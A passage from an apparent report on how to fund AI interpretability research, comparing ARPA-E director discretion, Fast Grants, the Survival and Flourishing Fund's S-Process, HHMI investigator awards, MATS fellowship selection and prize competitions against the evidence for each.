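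They then checked whether the projects below the line had done worse by comparing projects in the same program with similar budgets and the same type of lead organisation. The ranges in the table come from their standard errors.

| Result by early 2016 | Share of all finished projects | Gap for projects below the line | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 points lower | 20 lower to 9 higher |
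| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher | 20 lower to 25 higher |
| Market progress, such as private investment | 32% | 3.1 points higher | 14 lower to 20 higher |

Goldstein and Kearney describe the two groups as performing equally well on average, but the ranges are wide enough to include a large difference in either direction. In one comparison that went against the directors, the cutoff was based on each proposal's lowest score, and projects below it were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

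Even a precise finding of equal results would have two possible explanations. The directors may have known something that made up for the low scores, or neither they nor the reviewers may have been able to predict success. The study can't distinguish between these because it has no data on what happened to the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected. The paper also discloses that Kearney invests for a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E funded.

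An interpretability funder could copy ARPA-E's procedure more easily than it could set similar targets. One of ARPA-E's battery programs sought a system costing at most $250 per kilowatt-hour when the usual price was $800 to $1,200. A director with a target like that can back an odd design and find out fairly soon whether it worked. The Schmidt pilot's requirement to beat methods that work without a model's weights comes close to such a target, but "understand how models reason" gives an officer much less to check a hunch against. Three-year terms prevent an officer from defending old choices for decades, but they might be awkward in interpretability because the officer's most likely next employer is one of the companies whose models the grants examine.

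IFP, a Washington think tank, urged US agencies to give program officers more power when the White House asked for ideas in November 2025. It conceded that the evidence about problems in science funding is stronger than the evidence about solutions. It also proposed trials of "golden tickets", which let one reviewer put a project forward for funding when the others disagree. An interpretability funder could try this cheaply. The panel would still protect against unsound work, and each reviewer would get one chance to back a project over the others' objections, as an ARPA-E director can.

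### Fast Grants and its survey

In April 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants to pay for research on COVID-19. They described it a year later in Future, a magazine published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The application form took less than 30 minutes to complete. The first winners heard within 48 hours, and later rounds took up to two weeks. More than 6,000 scientists applied, and the founders made over 260 grants from a fund of more than $50 million.

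Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, read the applications. Each gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours, or four to eight minutes per application. At least three reviewers read each winning application, but it needed strong support from only one or two of them. The founders could move this quickly partly because they accepted only scientists who ran their own research groups and were already working on COVID-19. They had expected to find good work outside the most prestigious institutions, but a large share of the money went to the top twenty institutions. They didn't formally count reputation, but a reviewer with only a few minutes may rely on a familiar name. If an interpretability funder copied the scheme, it might work well for established groups and badly for newcomers.

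When the founders later surveyed the recipients, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. Many said they would become more ambitious (81%), work outside their usual field (62%) or pursue more ideas that others think unlikely (44%). Azoulay and Greenblatt cite the 78% figure in arguing that funders' attitudes to risk affect which research gets done.

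The survey is weak evidence for a funding mechanism. Only 81 recipients took part, and all of them had just benefited from an unusually flexible scheme, so they had reason to speak well of it. They could also say they would be bolder without having to act on it. Scientists who would change direction might choose worse projects, and the survey can't show whether they would. It supports the narrower conclusion that many successful scientists feel constrained by their grants.

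The same weakness affects the survey's estimate of how much difference the grants made. Of those who answered, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said it had come a few months sooner. The founders doubt the 64% figure, since most recipients might eventually have found money elsewhere. Their best guess is that Fast Grants sped up some important work by about six months. They could have tested this by asking applicants who narrowly missed out whether they did the work anyway. An interpretability funder could do the same a year after each round with a few dozen emails.

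### Fast schemes and regranting in AI safety

AI safety funders have adopted short application forms and quick replies. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* announced a 2023 scheme with a planned budget of $5 million and an optional track for applicants who needed an answer within two weeks. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. That call covers policy, not interpretability, but its timetable is unusually clear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, runs a slow scheme alongside a fast one, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Most of the times below are funders' own estimates or promises.

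| Scheme | First application | Time to an answer or payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | Under 30 minutes | 48 hours, later up to two weeks |
| Lightspeed Grants | 1 to 2 hours | 14 days on the quick track, otherwise 30 to 60 |
| Astralis Foundation | Under an hour | First reply within 4 weeks, decision within 8 |
| Coefficient Giving's technical call | 300 words | First reply within 2 weeks, decision about two months later |
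| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Speculation Grants | Fund's standard form | Usually paid within a month of approval |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, full round | Same form | 6 to 8 months |

The full round takes about as long as the quickest NIH decisions, so leaving the choice to a few people does not guarantee speed. Speculation Grants offset some of the delay by letting a trusted individual approve an early payment, which the fund later deducts from the amount the full round recommends. In 2025 about $6 million reached applicants this way before the round ended.

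Regranting removes another layer of approval. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, gives selected people, called regranters, their own budgets and posts their grants publicly. A regranter who works with a promising student may know more about the student than an application could convey. A large foundation has little reason to look for such students, because an officer can take nearly as long to check a $50,000 grant as a $5 million one.

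Lightspeed Grants is an example of small awards in interpretability, though it is not a regranting scheme. Its 2023 round included seven grants with "interpretability" in their names (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They ranged from $1,000 to $88,900 and totaled $412,600, not much more than the smallest single award in the Schmidt pilot. A funder can use seven small grants to test seven people or ideas, but none of these grants would pay for much computing or a senior researcher's salary.

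### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure

Giving several people discretion raises the question of how to combine their choices. Averaging would bring back the panel's bias against disputed ideas, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund avoids most of it with a method it calls the S-Process:

1. Applicants fill in one form. To be sure of a place in the round, an applicant must first win a Speculation Grant.
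2. Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, study the applications. Each states how much value a further dollar would add at every level of funding for each applicant. The value falls as an applicant receives more.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their figures.
4. Tallinn states in the same way how much he values letting each recommender direct a further dollar.
5. Software allocates the money in small steps. At each step a recommender's figures direct the next sum to whichever applicant that recommender now values most, given what everyone has already received.
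6. Tallinn reviews the result and can change it.

Two hypothetical recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $400,000 to divide among three interpretability groups. Tallinn trusts them equally, so they take turns directing $100,000 at a time, starting with Ana. Neither sees any value in giving a group more than $200,000. The table shows how much each recommender values each group's first and second $100,000.

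| Group | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 10, then 6 | 8, then 5 | 9, then 5.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 7, then 4 | 0, then 0 | 3.5, then 2 |
| Training data | 1, then 1 | 9, then 7 | 5, then 4 |

Ana gives her first $100,000 to probes, and Ben gives his to training data. Ana now values a first payment to circuit tracing (7) above a second one to probes (6), so she gives her other $100,000 to circuit tracing. Ben gives his to training data again. The probe and circuit-tracing groups receive $100,000 each and the training-data group receives $200,000. If the fund had used the average values, probes and training data would have received $200,000 each and circuit tracing nothing, because Ben sees no value in it. If Tallinn trusted Ana more and gave her three of the four turns, the last $100,000 would go to probes instead of training data.

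This simple version also rewards bluffing. Suppose Ana pretends that probes are worthless. Her first $100,000 then goes to circuit tracing, and Ben's goes to training data. Her second $100,000 also goes to circuit tracing, and Ben funds probes himself because they still have no money. By Ana's true values, the result is worth 22 instead of 19. The discussions make bluffing harder, since Ben could ask why she dislikes probes, but she still has a reason to try it.

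The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations from twelve recommenders. The fund had also added an artificial recommender that used everyone's average values, which accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. The three people on a track about protecting freedom, one of them anonymous, directed $13.99 million, though the fund had expected that track to give $2 million to $4 million. The recommendations included $276,000 for Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. Of that, $195,000 came from the freedom track and $80,000 from the six people on the main track.

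The fund is more open about disagreement than most because it marks any grant that a recommender publicly opposes. It marked two recommendations this way in 2025. However, it doesn't publish the reasons for each grant, so a rejected interpretability group can't tell whether the recommenders doubted its method or preferred other causes.

### Conflicts of interest

The people who know a small field best usually know the applicants too. ARPA-E passes a proposal to another director when the usual one has a conflict. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks recommenders to declare conflicts, and their colleagues vote on whether they should stand aside. In 2025 its main-track recommenders included the chief executive and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute was recommended for $1.607 million, nearly all of it from the freedom track and $46,000 from the main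 one. The small main-track amount is reassuring about the most direct kind of favouritism, but recusal can't stop the other recommenders from judging an organisation leniently when they have just spent months working with its leaders.

A donor can also overrule the procedure. In 2023 the recommenders' figures supported $223,000 for Max Tegmark's group at MIT, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give it $1 million. He and Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the other funder in that round. Tegmark's group later contributed to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one of the most valuable tests of an interpretability method, so personal knowledge may have helped Tallinn choose well. An outsider can't tell from one such grant whether it reflects good judgement or friendship, and would need to see many, including the failures.

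Company money raises a different problem, which is that funders may avoid research that would embarrass the companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to finance the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million. According to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, an outside body called the Meridian Institute managed the fund at first but said in June 2025 that the institute was closing. Some philanthropists also have ties to the companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. None of this shows that they avoid awkward research. Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz helps to finance, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI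 safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. A large grant for work likely to embarrass Anthropic would be a stronger test, because Moskovitz invested in that company.

### One dominant funder

Coefficient Giving supplied about three quarters of what the six large AI safety funders gave in 2025. When one funder is that large, its officers' blind spots affect the whole field. Suppose an unfashionable idea has a 30% chance of convincing any one funder. If three funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 66%. If all three consult the same experts, the chance stays near 30%. Researchers also have a reason to keep quiet about the weaknesses of a program that their main funder likes.

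Funders have tried to reduce this dependence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made more than a quarter of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Timaeus would have to raise about $275,000 from others to collect its full pledge of $206,000. This gives other donors a reason to evaluate Timaeus themselves, though some may move money from another group. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants the fund would have recommended with a larger budget. The list saves smaller donors work, but donors who follow it add money without adding an independent opinion.

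Grant programs with different advisers can still depend on the same donor. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund used different recommenders, but Tallinn was the largest funder of both. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value. One commenter thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. Companies would probably also pay researchers less, so each remaining dollar would buy more. But a group could still lose its funding mid-project before finding a replacement. A funder whose money doesn't depend on AI companies would therefore be worth more to interpretability than its size suggests, especially if it also chose its own advisers.

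## Long awards to individual researchers

Investigator awards let researchers choose their own projects for years at a time. Supporters argue that scientists attempt harder problems when one failure can't end their funding.

### Why the threat of losing money favours safe projects

The theory behind these awards comes from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011). In its model, a researcher works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. A familiar method has a known chance of success. A new method is less likely to succeed in the first period, but a success suggests that it is better than the familiar one. A researcher who explores tries the new method in the first period, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the familiar one.

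Suppose an interpretability researcher can keep improving ordinary probes, with a 50% chance of a useful result in each of two periods. The alternative is an untested way of reading a model's plans. There is a 50% chance that this method is sound and works 80% of the time. Otherwise, it never works. Its chance of working the first time is therefore 40%, but after one success the researcher knows it is sound. The table shows how many useful results the researcher can expect in total.

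| Project | Funding continues after a failure | Funding ends after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 | 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 |
| Novel | 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 | 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72 |

The novel project is slightly better when funding is secure, but the safe project is better if a failure ends the funding, even though the science is the same. The researcher who tries the novel method is more likely to fail at first, and would then lose the chance to return to probes. A longer award strengthens the case for exploring because the researcher has more time to use a discovery. With three secure periods, the novel project's advantage grows from 0.02 to 0.14 results. The example doesn't count the benefit of stopping early and spending the money on someone else.

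Rewards matter as well as security. Manso assumes that the funder sees the results but not which method the researcher used. In the example, a bonus for succeeding in the first period would favour the safe project, which earns it 50% of the time, compared with 40% for the novel project. A bonus for succeeding in both periods would favour the novel project, which earns it 32% of the time, compared with 25% for the safe one. A funder that wants exploration should therefore tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. Manso shows that when the new method is risky enough, the funder may even need to pay for an early failure, because failure is then the best evidence that the researcher tried something new.

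The funder must also commit in advance to keep paying after a failure, since it may prefer to stop once one happens. It must give feedback too, because a researcher who can't tell whether the first attempt worked can't decide whether to continue.

Secure funding has a drawback in this model, because the threat of losing money also discourages researchers from idling. Whether a funder should use that threat depends on whether its researchers are more tempted to idle or to play safe. In interpretability, playing safe is probably the greater danger, because someone who turns down a company's salary to do research at a university is unlikely to want to avoid research.

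Ederer and Manso tested the theory with a laboratory task in which people could repeat what worked or look for something better. Participants innovated more and performed better when their pay did not penalize early failure and rewarded later success than when they received a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. But a laboratory task is very different from a scientific career.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

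The best-known evidence from real careers is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity, with similar biologists who relied on the NIH.

HHMI's terms resembled the ones Manso recommends. It appointed most investigators for five years, with no fixed project, and gave those it dropped two more years of money to wind down. For renewal, investigators submitted their five best papers and a short plan, then defended their work before a panel of eminent scientists. The first review was lenient, with HHMI dropping 15.5% of investigators at the end of their first term and 28.3% of the rest at the end of their second. Publishing more highly cited papers improved an investigator's chances at the second review but made no detectable difference at the first. Azoulay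 and Greenblatt found that NIH panels were less forgiving and renewed risky work less often.

The study covers 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995. The comparison pool was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. Since HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, Azoulay and colleagues used propensity-score weighting to make the groups more alike:

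1. They estimated each scientist's probability p of an HHMI appointment from earlier publications, NIH funding, gender, career age, degree and type of laboratory.
2. They dropped 4 investigators whose records were too strong to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. This left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.
3. They gave each prize winner a weight proportional to p/(1 − p). A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment therefore counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance.
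4. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

By this method, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more "flops", papers that ranked lower by citations than anything they had published before their appointment. Their later papers shared about 10% fewer subject headings with their earlier ones, and a wider range of journals cited them. One would expect these results if security had led the researchers to explore.

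The investigators and the weighted prize winners published at similar rates for about three years after the appointments. The investigators began to publish more only after four or five years, and a typical three-year interpretability grant would have ended before then.

### How much of the gap HHMI caused

The 96% figure depends heavily on the method. The table converts the study's other estimates into percentages.

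| Comparison | All papers | Top 5% by citations | Top 1% by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, prize winners unweighted | 52% | 108% | 162% |
| Output, prize winners weighted | 25% | 67% | 126% |
| Change in output, prize winners unweighted | 19% | 34% | 44% |
| Change in output, prize winners weighted | 39% | 55% | 96% |

Azoulay and colleagues prefer the estimate in the last row because investigators had been unusually productive just before their appointments. A plain comparison of changes starts from that high base, so it may understate the benefit. Even the preferred estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range of 23% to 215% for papers in the top 1%.

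José Luis Ricón, who writes about science funding at Nintil, doubts that weighting can make these groups comparable. Before the appointments, the average investigator already had 8.5 papers in the top 1%, against 3.7 for the average prize winner. One of the 73 investigators had 73 such papers, while none of the 393 prize winners had more than 27. HHMI's jury also studied candidates' plans and credentials in depth, which the statistical model could not account for. The model scored 0.16 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. The low score matters because the jury was trying to identify people who would do outstanding work, so the part of its choice that the model did not explain was probably not just luck.

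Ricón compares the problem to choosing fund managers by their recent returns. Some prize winners may have matched the investigators on paper because of a lucky run, and their output would have returned to normal afterwards. The investigators' success would have lasted if the jury had recognised real ability. The weighted prize winners' output of highly cited papers did decline, as this explanation predicts. The explanation is a strong objection to the 96% figure because weighting gives the most influence to prize winners with unusually good records.

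Azoulay and colleagues use the flops to answer this objection, arguing that a jury that merely picked stars would not have picked people who then failed more often. But people who publish more papers usually publish more bad ones too. In the weighted comparison of output, investigators had 25% more papers and 37% more flops, so their share of flops was only slightly higher. Before any adjustment, researchers in both groups averaged about 3.5 flops. The change in subject headings is better evidence of exploration, although a larger budget also pays for more side projects.

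HHMI investigators also had generous budgets, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the investigators published no more per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. They reply that good ideas may be scarce, in which case output per dollar is a poor measure of what the program added. That may be true of the very best scientists, but a foundation still can't tell from it whether $1 million a year for one person is better than three smaller grants.

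Azoulay and colleagues have a better answer to the objection that an HHMI appointment might attract citations simply by making a scientist more famous. If so, papers published before the appointment should also have gained citations afterwards, and an earlier study found that this effect was very modest. On selection, they note that universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not simply apply. Ricón replies that universities would have nominated the kind of person HHMI was known to like. Azoulay and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that the jury was good at spotting future pioneers.

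The contrast with the NIH has also narrowed. The study describes a typical NIH grant as lasting three years, but its data on grant lengths go back to the 1970s. Ricón found that fewer than 10% of recent R01s run for three years or less. NIH grantees also had more freedom than their grants' terms suggested. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects, and reviewers advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammals. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. However, he recalled that his funding would have ended if he had lacked strong results when the grant came up for renewal.

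HHMI support probably helped its investigators produce more outstanding papers, but the true effect could easily be half the study's main estimate. The study can't show how much of the effect came from the length of the funding, as opposed to more money, expert feedback or the freedom to change direction.

### The NIH's own award to people

The NIH Director's Pioneer Award offers similar freedom for at most five years. Ricón summarises an NIH evaluation that compared 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with HHMI investigators, matched R01 holders and unsuccessful finalists. For part of the evaluation, 94 experts rated 1,923 papers. They judged the winners' work more innovative and important than that of matched R01 holders, and slightly less so than that of HHMI investigators, who typically kept their funding for about 15 years. A funder may therefore not need to promise decades of support.

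The same evaluation casts doubt on the awards' value for money. A Pioneer award cost about twice as much as an average R01, and the same money spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers. Most of those random sets of R01s also earned more total citations. The Pioneer winners produced more very highly cited papers, but the figures Ricón presents don't show whether they did so per dollar. A funder should prefer these awards only if it cares mainly about rare, exceptional results. Many interpretability funders do, since one reliable way to detect deception would be worth more than a hundred minor papers.

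In an earlier report on the award, about 80% of unsuccessful applicants said they had pursued their ideas at least in part, including 24% who had pursued them completely. An award can therefore add little to what would have happened anyway, even when the winner does excellent work, because excellent researchers are good at finding other funding.

### Whether longer grants make researchers bolder

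Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, isolated the effects of length and size by asking 4,175 American professors about imaginary grants. Each professor saw a grant of between $100,000 and $2 million that lasted 2 to 10 years, with both numbers chosen at random. They then picked the two most important changes it would allow, from a list of five:

- riskier projects
- faster work
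- projects less related to their current ones
- larger versions of current projects
- greater accuracy

Just over half of the professors chose riskier projects, and the length of the grant made no detectable difference on average. The estimates imply that doubling a grant's length would change that share by between -1 and +3 percentage points, so a large average effect is unlikely. Longer grants did reduce the emphasis on speed. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand current projects and less likely to start unrelated ones, so a funder that wants new directions may do better with several small grants.

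Doubling a grant's length increased the appeal of risky projects by about 7 points more among professors with tenure (a permanent university post) than among others. Myers and Tham suggest that a long grant encourages risk only in people whose jobs are already secure. A researcher whose contract ends next year still has to produce something by then, even with a ten-year grant.

In a second experiment, the professors chose between shorter and longer grants. They would give up only about $57,000, or 7%, of a grant averaging $782,000 for an extra year to spend the rest. Spreading the same money over more years is therefore worth little to them.

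The survey asked about hypothetical grants, and only about 3% of the professors invited completed it. The experiment also left out much of what HHMI offered, including a lenient first review, expert feedback and the prospect of renewal. It still suggests that a funder can't make researchers bold just by changing a grant's length. This does not contradict the HHMI study, since most HHMI investigators had tenure or were close to it.

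### Who could hold such an award in interpretability

HHMI required candidates to have a tenured or tenure-track post and looked for an important paper written without their former supervisor. Few people in interpretability meet that standard, because the field is young and many of its most experienced researchers work for companies. Their papers often come from large teams, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell who had the idea.

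Ricón puts HHMI's support at about $1 million per investigator per year. Ten interpretability awards at that rate would cost $70 million over seven years, less than half of Coefficient Giving's commitment to Resolution. Finding ten people whose work would change as a result would be much harder than finding the money. A professor who already has several grants might do nearly the same research without the award, as many of the rejected Pioneer applicants did.

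Recently tenured professors are probably the best candidates, because they have secure jobs and can supervise students. Supervision matters because the field is so short of senior people. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90. Talented students probably sought out the HHMI laboratories, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, a long award could let a professor promise a doctoral student several years of support, which a two-year project grant can't do.

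The survey suggests that a longer project grant might not make researchers at nonprofits bolder, because they often have no equivalent of tenure. An award would need to pay the researcher's own salary and include a wind-down period like HHMI's to provide the job security that tenure gives professors. Both terms would add to the cost.

Recruiting someone from a company would cost more. Seven years at the bottom of Anthropic's June 2026 pay range comes to $2.45 million in salary alone. The researcher would also lose access to the company's private models. In return, the field might gain a supervisor for newcomers. Such an award makes sense for a researcher who wants to study something the company won't support, but much less for one who would continue the same project elsewhere.

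Finding reviewers to give feedback would also be difficult. HHMI barred its own investigators from its review panels, but biology has enough other eminent reviewers. If interpretability's ten leading independent researchers all held awards, most of the remaining experts would work for companies with an interest in the results. A funder could invite statisticians or neuroscientists instead, but they would find it harder to tell which interpretability methods had already failed.

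The delay before HHMI's benefits appeared is the strongest reason for caution. With the same delay in interpretability, awards made in 2027 would show little advantage before 2031. Interpretability experiments usually take less time than biological ones, so the delay might be shorter, but nobody has measured it. A funder who expects very powerful AI within three years should spend little on long awards. One who thinks the problem will last a decade has better reason to try a few, probably with five-year terms at first.

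### Fellowships as the early-career version

Fellowships also support people, but for months at a time and before they have much of a track record. MATS, one of the largest in AI safety, pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of that cohort's presentations featured interpretability.

MATS made offers to roughly one in 18 of the about 2,200 people who applied for its summer 2026 cohort. According to *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (MATS, 2026), MATS used a language model to screen the applications and score the remaining ones on research, technical and personal skills. About 600 applicants advanced, and mentors then ranked those who had applied to work with them. Interpretability mentors gave particular weight to mathematics and research skills.

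MATS then used earlier cohorts to check whether applications predict how well fellows do. The applications explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. MATS summarises this as at most about 25%, which is inconsistent with the 34% figure, but its conclusion that selection is noisy is fair. No single item was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that MATS can at best identify the applicants least likely to succeed. NIH panels seem to have much the same limits.

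Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of success. Mentors rated fellows on several qualities, but a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation. Many mentors had chosen the fellows they later rated, so the same first impression could have affected both judgements. On the other hand, the analysis covers only people whom MATS admitted. Applications might look more informative if MATS could also see how rejected applicants would have done.

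This also affects the finding about CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. In three cohorts, the test predicted who got in, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but selection could produce the same pattern even if coding skill matters. Suppose MATS scores coding and research out of 10 and admits anyone with a total of at least 12. An applicant with 4 for coding needs 8 for research, while one with 9 for coding needs only 3. Among those admitted, the weaker coders then tend to be better researchers, which can offset their weaker coding in the ratings. MATS could check whether this is happening by ignoring the test for a random group of applicants and comparing how they do.

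For 2026, many mentors also asked applicants to take a test of research taste, in which they judged an imaginary research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it. Of those in the top tier, 47% were ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 12% of those in the bottom tier. The test's AUROC was 0.634, about the same as the main application score's. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so using both might help. But being ranked shows only that a mentor wanted the applicant, and MATS had no ratings of that cohort's work when it did the analysis. The test was also vulnerable to AI, since the 24 people MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored about as well on average as those in the top tier.

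Fellowships may be most useful to other funders as a chance to see how someone works. A few months of research show how a person responds when an experiment fails, which no application can. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that fellows saw funding as a greater obstacle to their careers by the end of the program, even as most other obstacles shrank. A foundation could offer some of these fellows a year or two of salary and computing with no fixed project. Because mentors' ratings depend heavily on a general impression, the foundation should also ask someone outside the fellowship to read what each candidate produced.

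## Prizes and competitions

A prize pays researchers after they have produced a result, while fellowships and long awards pay them before anyone knows what they will find. The funder of a prize doesn't have to predict who will succeed, but the researchers have to cover the cost of the work until the prize is paid.

### Who pays for failure

Some prizes reward meeting a stated target, such as $1 million for the first lie detector to pass a set test. If nobody succeeds, the funder keeps its money and the entrants lose what they spent.

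Other prizes reward research that already exists, so earlier funders have paid for the failures. The main risk for the new funder is that its money changes nothing. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* describes a grant for a prize that rewarded clear explanations. The foundation estimated a 60% chance that the prize would have run equally well without its help. A prize for past work does more if winners use the money for new work, which makes it much like an investigator award. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* gives the example of the Louis-Jeantet Prize for Medicine, which is worth over half a million euros and is intended to advance the winner's research.

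In a benchmark competition, the funder scores every entry on the same test and pays the top scorers, even if their scores are low. The K Prize, a contest for AI systems that write code, paid $50,000 to the winner of its first round in 2025 for answering 7.5% of the questions correctly, according to TechCrunch's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*. The funder therefore risks paying for a poor entry, and the losers still cover their own costs. The K Prize also has a target, since its founder has promised $1 million for the first open-source model to score above 90%.

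### Tests that entrants can't easily game

A target prize requires the funder to define success in advance, and it gives entrants a strong reason to meet that definition with as little effort as possible. Before the DeepMind team cleaned its data on harmful requests, only the harmless examples contained questions. If that data had been the test for a prize, an entrant could have scored well by looking for question marks.

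Entrants can also pass by luck if they have enough attempts. A detector that is right 80% of the time has a 0.6% chance of passing a test of 100 examples with a pass mark of 90. If entrants submit 200 such detectors whose errors are unrelated, there is a 68% chance that at least one passes. This is a realistic worry, because ARC Prize (2024), which runs contests on reasoning puzzles for AI, received 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams in one year. A longer test reduces this risk, and so does a secret test that each team can take only once. The K Prize goes further and collects its test questions after entries close (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*).

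The target also has to be clear enough to settle disputes. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument to measure longitude. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but waited until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, 2011). An interpretability challenge avoided such a dispute. Stephen Casper challenged researchers to recover the rule that had labelled a network's training data. According to *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, the winners instead explained how the network worked and argued that nobody could practically recover the rule from it. Casper accepted this, and he and Neel Nanda gave $1,500 to a charity at the winners' request. If $1 million had been at stake, a rival team might well have objected.

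### How many teams will enter

Suppose a foundation offers $1 million for a lie detector, to be shared equally among all the teams that succeed. Each team has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, and must spend $30,000 to enter. If n teams enter, each can expect to win

$1,000,000 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) ÷ n

With 23 teams this is $30,115, just enough to cover the cost. With 24 it is $29,500, so the 24th team stays out. The first row of the table shows this result, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

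| Assumption | Teams | Chance that someone succeeds | Total entry costs | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any team can afford to enter | 23 | 69% | $690,000 | $693,000 |
| All teams rely on an idea with a 50% chance of being right | 11 | 34% | $330,000 | $343,000 |
| Only five teams can afford to enter | 5 | 23% | $150,000 | $226,000 |

In the second row, each team has a 10% chance if the shared idea is right and none if it is wrong, so its overall chance is still 5%. Many interpretability methods share assumptions in this way, so a large number of entrants would make success seem more likely than it is.

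The prize is no cheaper than grants on average. If the foundation gave 23 teams $30,000 each, it would spend $690,000 for the same 69% chance. With the prize, it doesn't have to find those teams, and it pays nothing if they all fail. But each team has to accept a 95% chance of losing $30,000 for a 5% chance of winning about $600,000. A company can take that risk, but a doctoral student or a small nonprofit usually can't.

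If only five well-funded teams can enter, each expects a profit of about $15,000, and the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 23%. Each team would need a 21% chance of success, instead of 5%, to bring the overall chance back to 69%. The best company laboratories may be that much better than everyone else, but they are the teams most likely to build a lie detector without a prize. The prize could therefore add little even if one of them wins.

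A funder can open a prize to more teams by paying some of their costs in advance. If the foundation covered $20,000 of each team's costs, a prize of about $333,000 would attract the same 23 teams. The foundation would still expect to spend about $690,000, but each team would risk only $10,000. It would need some light screening to keep out people who wanted only the $20,000. ARC Prize (2026) eases the burden on teams by paying part of its money during the contest, including $37,500 for the best open-source entries up to the end of June. The K Prize limits how much computing power entries can use, which helps small teams but makes the result less informative about the largest models.

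Entrants often spend more than this calculation predicts. In the contest for a $10 million prize for suborbital spaceflight, 26 teams together spent over $100 million, according to Brunt and colleagues. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School told Xconomy (2009) that people in most contests spend more than they can win back, because they also care about status, learning and fun. This benefits the sponsor, but it may hurt interpretability as a whole if senior researchers spend months on losing entries, much as they do on rejected grant applications. A rule that every entrant must publish its code would let others use some of that work.

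### A century of prizes for farm machinery

Most arguments about target prizes rest on a few famous cases like Harrison's. Brunt and colleagues used far more data, from the Royal Agricultural Society of England's competitions between 1839 and 1939. The society announced its prizes a year before each annual show. Its engineers then tested the machines, often on working farms, and withheld a prize if no machine was good enough. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the society made 1,986 awards.

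When the society doubled the prize money for a category of machinery, entries rose by 7%. An additional medal raised them by 12%. Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by 23%, but larger prizes attracted no more entrants. The average cash prize was about a third of the price of one winning machine. Winners could also advertise the society's approval to buyers, which was probably worth more to them than the cash.

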